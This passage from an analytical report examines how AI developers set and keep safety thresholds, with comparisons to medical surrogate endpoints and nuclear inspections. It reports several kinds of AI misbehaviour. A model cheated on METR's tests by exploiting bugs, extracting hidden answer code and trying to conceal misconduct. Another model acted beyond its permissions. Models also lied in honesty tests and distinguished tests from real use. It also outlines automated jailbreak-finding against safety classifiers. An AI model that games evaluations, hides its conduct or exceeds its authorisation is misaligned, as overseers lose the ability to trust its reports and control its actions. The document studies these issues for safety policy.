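xAI (2025) kept both limits in the version of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI. In April 2026 the company reported its best result so far. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27 per cent and suggests that the model had become better at following instructions. xAI used a modified version of MASK, however, and tested only the version in which a single agent answers. It left out the version in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfered with theirs.

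xAI (2026) then replaced the framework with one that took effect on 30 June and contains neither limit. The new framework allows a release only if xAI judges the risks "acceptable", after considering risk tiers and safety margins for which it gives no figures. Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the honesty result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

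xAI had also changed the grading, and no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is reasonable, since obvious role-play deceives nobody, and Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 per cent under the new rules. But xAI hasn't given a score for any one model under both gradings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 27 per cent came from greater honesty. A limit of 50 per cent would be useless on the new test. With a limit of 1 per cent, Grok 4.5 would have passed and Grok 4.6 would have failed, since it lied almost three times as often, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

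xAI doesn't seem to have dropped the limits to get a particular model released. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 per cent of those on chemistry, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. On those tests, which may differ from the original one, both models would have met the old limit of 1 in 20. The loss will matter if a later model does worse. The Grok 4.6 card also says that the model scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but the June framework doesn't state any such thresholds, so readers can't check the claim.

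### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic (2026) sets success levels for its safety work in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The first goals date from 19 February 2026. Five days later, the policy that dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause took effect. Each goal has a target date and a description of what Anthropic will do, and many include a statement of how confident the company is. Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", meaning a public deadline should make its departments work together on things they might otherwise put off. The company logs every change and keeps the old wording in an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

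| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Completed by 8 July |
| Prototype of extreme security, first phase | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | Not stated | "Broadly achieved" |
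| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Retired 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October |

No goal in the archive has the verdict "missed". That may partly reflect good work, but some of the goals were easy to meet. The follow-up to the data report required Anthropic either to publish a new goal within six weeks or to announce that it wouldn't, and it made the announcement. A goal due in January 2027, on slowing the pace of AI development, also lets Anthropic either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to.

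The jailbreak goal was much harder. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It promised to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all of these outsiders combined. It would test completion with a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on 24 pairs, each combining one of 8 questions from its bounty programme with one of 3 generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic had set itself a January deadline and was only moderately confident of meeting it.

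However, the result supports a narrower claim than the one in the goal. The comparison covered biological weapons, not chemical ones. It also measured the system against the best single human submission on each pair, and hundreds of people together may find more kinds of jailbreak than the best of them does alone. If the 24 pairs were independent, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system matches people on at least 88 per cent of such pairs. But the pairs use the same 8 questions three times each, and the figure falls to 69 per cent if only the questions are counted. Anthropic wrote the test, ran it and judged the result, and in October it was still planning to publish a fuller account.

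Finding jailbreaks also doesn't make a model safer until someone fixes them. A system that breaks the classifiers in two days is valuable to Anthropic's defenders, but the goal set a milestone only for finding attacks. It set no success level for the safeguards, such as a limit on how many of the system's attacks could still work by the deadline.

### A moved deadline and a retired goal

The security prototype was meant to find out what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme precautions, such as isolated networks and strict physical controls. The first phase required only a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on a wider effort to strengthen its existing systems. Anthropic expected that effort to do more for safety, and after early discussions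 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

The change may well have been right, because most attackers look for the weakest point in a system, and a prototype of a future network doesn't protect the present one. By October the company had produced the inventory and built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. It said it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

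But the episode shows that a deadline does little to constrain a developer that can move it. Anthropic promises to try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but it gave a different reason in this case. A company with several safety projects can almost always say that another one matters more. A stricter rule would let the company move a deadline once, for a stated period, and count a second delay as a failure.

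The alignment goal had a less clear endpoint. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic would check its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. It would also assess its models' behaviour, partly through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Finally, it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were aligned, probably by checking whether its tests could detect models that it had deliberately made misaligned.

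On 19 October, Anthropic reported on each part and retired the goal while it considered which goals would work best for alignment. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking the training data, because the check had found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

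Anthropic did not fully meet the goal as literally stated. It fell short on red-teaming, part of the work in which it had high confidence, and did better on interpretability, in which it had only moderate confidence. Stopping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but the goal had limited this check to conflicts that Claude could detect. An empty result might therefore mean that the data was clean or that Claude had missed the same problems as the other reviews.

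The only remaining promise on alignment is to publish the current constitution within 90 days. Anthropic loosened this promise in July, though it described the change as a clarification. In February, the 90 days ran from an internal update of the document. Since July, they have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new version, which comes later.

### One goal rewritten with two levels

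The roadmap sets success levels for its goals but attaches no consequence to missing them, and no result would oblige Anthropic to stop or restrict anything. Some of these levels are vague. For example, one current goal is to finish a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The worst outcome for the company is an embarrassing entry in its log. That puts some pressure on a firm that markets itself on safety, but only if outsiders read the log and care about what it shows.

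The red-teaming part of the alignment goal could have had both levels. The following version is an illustration with invented numbers, not Anthropic's text.

> By 1 October 2026, an outside group will give Anthropic's auditors 40 models, of which 20 are deliberately misaligned. The auditors will not know which. They reach the success level if they identify at least 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag no more than 2 of the others, and Anthropic may then report the milestone as met. If they identify 12 or fewer, the result is a serious failure, and Anthropic may not use its alignment assessment as a reason to release any new model, or to let one work unsupervised, until it passes a repeat test with new models. After any other result, Anthropic will publish what the auditors missed or got wrong and repeat the test once, with new models, by 1 January 2027. If it has not reached the success level by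 then, or has not run the test, the consequence for serious failure applies.

If the auditors can detect 95 per cent of such models, they will find at least 18 of the 20 about 92 per cent of the time. If they can detect only 70 per cent, they will do so about 4 per cent of the time. If they can detect half, they will fall to the serious-failure level 87 per cent of the time. The test is small enough to be practical, although making 20 convincingly different misaligned models would be a lot of work. Deliberately misaligned models may also be easier to catch than accidentally misaligned ones.

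Under this version, Anthropic would have had until January to finish the planned red-teaming. If it missed that deadline, it would have lost the right to rely on the assessment. Anthropic could reasonably object that such a rule would discourage it from setting ambitious public goals. To address this, serious-failure levels could apply only to work that a release's safety depends on, and not to things like late policy papers.

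### Promising effort instead of results

A developer can avoid the difficulty of measuring results by committing resources instead. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

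Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

An input such as processor time is in principle easy to verify, because a company knows how its processors are used. The company also controls it, whereas a research team can work hard and still fail to solve its problem. This promise was nevertheless hard to check, because it covered four years and set no minimum for any one of them. OpenAI could have allocated nothing in the first year and still said that it would catch up.

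OpenAI's promise was also based on a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose the company had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 three years later. It could keep its promise with 20 units, by then 2 per cent of the total. A better commitment would promise a share of each year's computing power and require the company to publish the amount used. It would also set a serious-failure level, perhaps half the promised share, at which the company must explain itself to its board or delay its next large training run. Meeting even this commitment would show that OpenAI had made an effort, but not that the work had succeeded.

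### Two delays without published levels

Safety standards have held back work in 2026, but not through levels published in advance. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model sometimes did things in internal tests that it was not authorised to do.

This was a limit on behaviour, like xAI's limit on dishonesty, and OpenAI held the model back. But the Preparedness Framework sets no level for how often a model may exceed its permissions, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rate it measured or the rate it would have accepted. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken limit. When it releases a successor, they won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

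Anthropic's six-week delay runs until January 2027, when pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is due to begin for its next models. The roadmap doesn't require any of its goals to be met before a training run starts, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a test that its safety work must pass before January. As far as outsiders can tell, the delay will end on schedule whether or not the safety work has reached a given level of success. Six weeks of extra work on safeguards may be very valuable, but the length of the delay doesn't show whether that work is finished.

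xAI published a number and released a model that exceeded it, while OpenAI held back a model without having published one. A written level is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Its advantage is that people outside the company can see when restraint fails, as they could with Grok Code Fast 1 by comparing two of xAI's own documents.

### Grades in words

Anthropic grades the risk from misaligned models in its system cards with words such as "very low" and "low". It uses the same language in the roadmap, where it describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its current models as "very low (though not negligible)", given its tests and monitoring.

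These words rank risks but don't show how large they are. If one model's risk is "very low" and its successor's is "low", readers know the risk has risen, but not whether it rose by half or a hundredfold. They also can't add up the risks from several developers. Suppose five developers each describe their yearly risk of catastrophe as very low. If they all mean 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 0.05 per cent. If they all mean 1 in 100, it is almost 5 per cent, which few people would call low.

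Companies don't share a scale for rating risk either. xAI concluded that Grok Code Fast 1 presented "a low risk" of misuse and loss of control, in the same model card where it reported the model's 71.9 per cent dishonesty rate. For Grok 4.20, xAI claimed only that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. A developer could truthfully say that of every new model while the total risk grew severalfold.

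Anthropic has a fair reason to avoid a single figure for the risk. Nobody has observed a catastrophic act of sabotage by an AI, so giving a number like 0.3 per cent would imply more knowledge than anyone has. Readers probably learn more from the company's published arguments that a model is unlikely to cause harm or escape detection than they would from a number. But a range would convey the size of the risk without false precision.

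The same goes for the roadmap's "moderate" and "high" confidence. If Anthropic had given each goal a 60 or 90 per cent chance of success, outsiders could eventually check whether the goals in each group succeeded about that often.

A grade in words can still work as a threshold if the developer defines it and commits to a response. For example, Anthropic could define "very low" as a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 and "low" as a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000. It could then require an outside review before releasing a model that moved from "very low" to "low", and keep a model that moved above "low" inside the company.

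## Whether test results can stand in for safety

A developer that measures the wrong thing may be no safer, even if it chooses its thresholds carefully, tests a large enough sample and keeps every promise it made about the result. Suppose it trains a model to refuse all 500 requests on a public list of dangerous questions. The refusal rate on that list rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the risk hardly changes because people who word the same questions differently still get answers.

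An indicator can stand in for a risk only if changing the indicator changes the risk. This must be true in the range where the developer sets the threshold, and it must remain true once people are trying to reach that threshold. A correlation isn't enough, because careful developers may get high refusal scores while doing many kinds of safety work, some of which also prevents harm. A careless developer that copied only the training that raises the score would get the same score without doing the other safety work.

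### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. To find out whether a drug prevents deaths, they may have to follow thousands of patients for years, so they often use something quicker to measure, such as blood pressure. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

Extra heartbeats once seemed to be a good stand-in for the risk of death after a heart attack. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to these premature beats, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had reason to expect those drugs to save lives.

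The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial after following patients for an average of 10 months because the drugs were increasing deaths. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

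The drugs had worked by the surrogate's standard. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that they suppressed the extra beats. A second trial, of another drug, ended early in 1992, also because more of the patients taking it had died.

The extra beats may still have been dangerous. A drug can affect survival through the extra beats and in other ways, so that roughly

change in deaths = change through the extra beats × change through everything else

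If suppressing the beats would by itself have halved deaths, the drugs' other effects must have multiplied deaths by five to make them 2.5 times as high (0.5 × 5 = 2.5). The surrogate measured only the first effect. AI safety measures can have side effects too. Training that makes a model tell fewer lies that testers can detect might also make its remaining lies harder to detect, and counting the detected lies would show only the improvement.

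In a smaller trial of a drug called lorcainide, the surrogate measure left out patients who had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients examined on the drug had severe irregular heartbeats (8 per cent), compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo (38 per cent). But by then 9 of the 48 people given the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 given the placebo. If deaths are counted along with severe irregular heartbeats, the rates become 11 in 33 on the drug (33 per cent) and 14 in 35 on the placebo (40 per cent), and most of the drug's advantage disappears. The researchers who ran the trial still called lorcainide "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", adding that they hadn't designed the study to evaluate survival.

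Trials that count deaths have also found unexpected benefits. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits surprising trial results with bringing beta-blockers into wide use for heart failure.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors drew too broad a conclusion from CAST by extending its result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the researchers hadn't studied. Evidence for or against a surrogate applies only to the kind of patient in the trial. Likewise, a test that predicted harm well for one generation of AI models may not do so for the next.

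### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

Nuclear regulation provides the closest precedent for graded levels in AI. In April 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, began grading reactors green, white, yellow or red, using inspection findings and indicators that the plants report themselves. One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns for every 7,000 hours that a reactor runs. *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, a table on a Taiwanese government website, gives levels for the same indicator that appear to match the American ones:

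| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Meaning in the US scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or fewer | No extra oversight |
| White | More than 3.0 | Oversight may increase |
| Yellow | More than 6.0 | The NRC must take specific actions |
| Red | More than 25 | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

A plant calculates its figure by multiplying its shutdowns over the past four quarters by 7,000 and dividing by the hours it ran. A plant that ran for 8,000 hours has a figure of 2.6 with three shutdowns and 3.5 with four, so the fourth shutdown moves it from green to white.

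For some other indicators, the NRC set no yellow or red level because it couldn't tie them directly to risk. That was more honest than inventing a number, but it means these indicators can never turn red, however bad the result.

The count includes shutdowns that operators start by hand. In 2000, some people in the industry told the NRC that this could send the wrong signal, presumably because operators with three shutdowns on record might hesitate to order a fourth. The plant would then be more dangerous even though its rating stayed green.

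A nuclear plant can be rated green while it is unsafe, as Davis-Besse in Ohio was. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the plant received only green ratings from April 2000 until March 2002, when workers discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten into the steel. According to NRC (2002), the cavity went all the way through the 6.63-inch lid to a thin steel liner, which held back the pressure even though it wasn't designed to. If the liner had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with great uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

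The plant did monitor leaks. NRC rules allowed up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but the nozzle that did the damage leaked only about 0.025 gallons a minute. Tests had shown that leaking acid could eat away about 4 inches of steel a year, even at leak rates too small for the plants' systems to measure directly. The 1-gallon limit may be a sensible guard against losing cooling water quickly, but it did not guard against corrosion, which could dissolve the lid while the leak stayed far inside the green range.

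The overall leak rate was 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. After a repair in 1999, it settled at 0.15 to 0.25, up to four times the old rate, but the NRC didn't pursue the difference because it was still well below the limit. A second threshold based on change, such as double the plant's usual rate, would have prompted an investigation more than two years before workers found the cavity.

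There were other signs that no indicator covered. Staff cleaned acid deposits out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. The filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. GAO also reports that after the discovery, the NRC found many signs that the plant's owner had put production ahead of safety. Neither the indicators nor the inspections directly assessed whether the owner was doing this.

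The good ratings made these signs easier to miss. The NRC inspected plants less if it considered them good performers, and under the new scheme its inspection reports left out anything it regarded as minor, including leaks below the limit. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it cut back its other safety checks because a model had passed a benchmark.

GAO recommended that the NRC find a way to detect early signs of declining safety. The NRC disagreed, arguing that this would come too close to managing the plants itself. It later changed its inspections to better detect declining performance. In the NRC's defence, one bad case among the 104 reactors then licensed can't show how often a green rating was wrong, and a high number of shutdowns is still a good reason to look harder at a plant.

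### Safety scores that rise with capability

AI developers have far less experience with indicators than the nuclear industry does. In *Safetywashing*, an early attempt to check what AI safety tests measure, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models did well on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable in general.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. This was the single number that best captured the differences between the models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. If no two models tie, the formula is

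correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of them are out by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 per cent.

In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
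|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

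A developer whose safety milestone was a score of 80 per cent on TruthfulQA could probably reach it by training a larger model. That model would probably also contain more information about weapons, so the developer could meet the milestone while the total risk went up.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, which is a benefit even if nobody was working on safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since whatever the score depends on besides general ability could be unimportant.

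Capability can also enter a score through its formula. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model that claims to be 60 per cent sure is right 60 per cent of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always claims 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores

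0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always claims to be certain is overconfident, yet its Brier score is only 0.10 (lower is better). A limit of 0.15 would pass this model and fail a well-calibrated one that scored above the limit. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates calibration error.

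These figures are for 2024 models, and the pattern may have changed since. In OpenAI's 2026 cyber jailbreak tests, for instance, Astra refused far more often than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because OpenAI had worked so hard on Astra's safeguards. The paper also compared the safety scores only with the models' capability and training compute, so it couldn't show whether any of the scores predicted harm.

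### Benchmark scores and beginners in a laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 came closer to an answer. By then, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models helped beginners do the practical work.

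In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

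The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. With the models, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Anyone judging the danger from the benchmarks alone would have expected a very different result. A group of biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with the models and 12 per cent without.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Other measures favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 steps, the group with the models was ahead on 21. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated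 that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether these models crossed a developer's threshold would therefore depend on how the developer had worded it. If the threshold was a statistically significant rise in the number of people who finished the core tasks, the models were below it. But the developer could instead have adapted the rule that Anterola and colleagues suggest for biological attacks, and set the threshold at a 10 per cent chance that the models at least double success on a typical laboratory task. If the uncertainty in the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that chance is about 13 per cent, so the models would have crossed the threshold.

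Such strong benchmark scores may have led to so little success because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and would notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. Using the models more didn't help, at least with growing cells.

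The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. The trial could therefore underestimate what a more practised user would achieve, and the models have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A developer should be especially careful not to use it as proof that a model is below a threshold, since biology tests already tend towards a result of "not crossed".

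The trial was also a stand-in. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial was closer to the real danger than a benchmark is, but much slower. It ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February, when developers were already releasing newer models. A developer can't run a trial like this before every release, but could run one every year or two to check whether its benchmark levels are set correctly.

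### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026) had difficulty scoring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

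The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6's time horizon puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

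Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. If the threshold were 100 hours, the model would be above it only under the last rule. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model can do honestly, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a flaw in a test takes skill, some of which might be useful in a cyberattack. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The lorcainide trial had a similar problem, because the patients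 missing from the heartbeat figures were not a random selection.

A commitment that uses time horizons should therefore specify in advance how to count cheating. It could also specify that if different ways of counting it lead to different verdicts, the result is unresolved and the default verdict applies. Otherwise a developer under pressure to release would have a good reason to prefer the 11.3-hour figure.

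METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That is probably right, but a model that cheats on one set of tests may cheat on others. A trend also shows only what to expect of a typical new model, so it is little help in recognising an unusual one.

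An imprecise indicator can still be enough when a model is far from the threshold. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model low-risk. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but with a threshold of 40 hours, the uncertainty wouldn't have mattered.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, including attempts to conceal misconduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to deployment. A developer that trained a model to meet a limit like xAI's on dishonesty could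 make it more honest or just better at passing the test, and couldn't tell which from the score alone.

### Why developers still need these indicators

Developers can't measure catastrophic risk directly. The CAST researchers could count deaths, and had their answer about two years after the trial began. The arithmetic that makes rare jailbreaks hard to detect also applies to catastrophes. It would take about 3,000 years without an AI catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. AI developers therefore depend on surrogates even more than medical researchers do, and have much less opportunity to check them.

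Estimating the risk doesn't remove the problem. Before Davis-Besse shut down for inspection, the NRC calculated the chance that a broken nozzle would lead to a damaged core:

1 in 50 × 1 in 370 = 1 in 18,500 a year

GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable, and GAO concluded that it understated the risk. A risk estimate can include only dangers that someone has thought of, and this one covered a nozzle breaking off, whereas the worst damage turned out to be a hole in the lid.

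Tests of outputs have practical advantages over both. An automated benchmark costs little compared with an eight-week laboratory trial, so a developer can run it on every new version and compare the results. Repeated measurements can reveal a change even when each one is within the limit, as the leak rate measurements at Davis-Besse did. Outsiders can rerun a public test or compare its result with a published limit, which is much easier than checking an expert's opinion that a model is safe.

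The main objection is that a poor indicator can be worse than none if people relax when they see a good score, as the NRC did. This is a strong argument against using a good score to justify fewer checks, but a weaker one against acting on a bad score, because the two often aren't equally strong evidence.

Take an invented test that 40 per cent of unsafe models fail, along with 1 per cent of safe ones. Before the test, the chance that a model is unsafe is 10 per cent. If it fails, the chance rises to

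(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 82 per cent

If a model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls only to about 6 per cent, because most unsafe models pass too. If developers train their models on similar tests until only 5 per cent of unsafe models fail, a pass leaves the chance at 9.6 per cent, which is hardly reassuring. A failure still raises it to 36 per cent.

A bad score is informative when safe systems rarely get one. Jailbreak tests usually meet this condition. If a tester gets weapons instructions out of a model, the defences have a hole, whatever the other results. If nobody gets through, the defences may be strong or the testers may have been weak. METR similarly holds that frequent cheating is good evidence of a problem, but that an absence of cheating may not be good evidence that the problem has gone.

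A high score on a biology benchmark is worrying, but the laboratory trial suggests it may have a fairly harmless explanation, which is that the model knows things beginners can't put to use. Such a score justifies precautions that are easy to take, but it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A low score can be more informative if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's ability and the model wasn't holding back.

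One indicator can be enough for a serious-failure level if safe systems rarely reach that level. A success level also needs evidence that an unsafe system would have failed the test. For example, if testers break a model's defences, the developer has good reason to hold back the release. If they don't, the developer should not claim the milestone until the same testers have shown that they can break a model it has deliberately weakened.

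## Measuring automated AI research by its output

Developers usually define the capability threshold for automated AI research by an output, the speed at which AI improves. That speed is hard to measure, and by November 2026 Anthropic and its outside reviewers disagreed over whether the company had already crossed its own threshold.

### Why the threshold is a rate

Automated research isn't a harm in itself, but Anterola and colleagues think it could bring on many dangers sooner, before defences are ready, and could make new models harder to understand. They therefore treat it separately from weapons and cyberattacks. They also don't think anyone can yet apply an expected-harm model to it, because it has no precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar reason for watching AI research, which is that acceleration there could make all the other threats develop very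 quickly.

The rate of progress shows how much time is left to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at the normal pace, and the safeguards against it take 18 months to build. If the pace doubles, the capability arrives after one year, six months before the safeguards are ready.

The alternative is to ask whether a model can do a researcher's job. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model also meets Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. But research can speed up a great deal before then if people work with very capable assistants. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

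### Three developers' levels

In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's Critical level requires a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. Google DeepMind's level requires "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure.

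Anthropic has since changed its baseline. To meet the threshold in the July 2026 version, progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it saw before AI helped much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

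Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In an example from Anthropic's policy, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

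Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up can produce the same amount of extra progress. If progress is normally 15 points a year on some index, a year at double speed yields 30 points, 15 more than normal. Three months at five times the normal speed yield 18.75 points instead of 3.75, which is also 15 more.

They therefore propose a minimum threshold for all developers, which is met when a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Anthropic's stricter rule could apply alongside it. But the minimum threshold would miss slower acceleration. A developer that progressed at twice its usual pace for five years would gain 75 extra points without reaching it.

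### The three-step test

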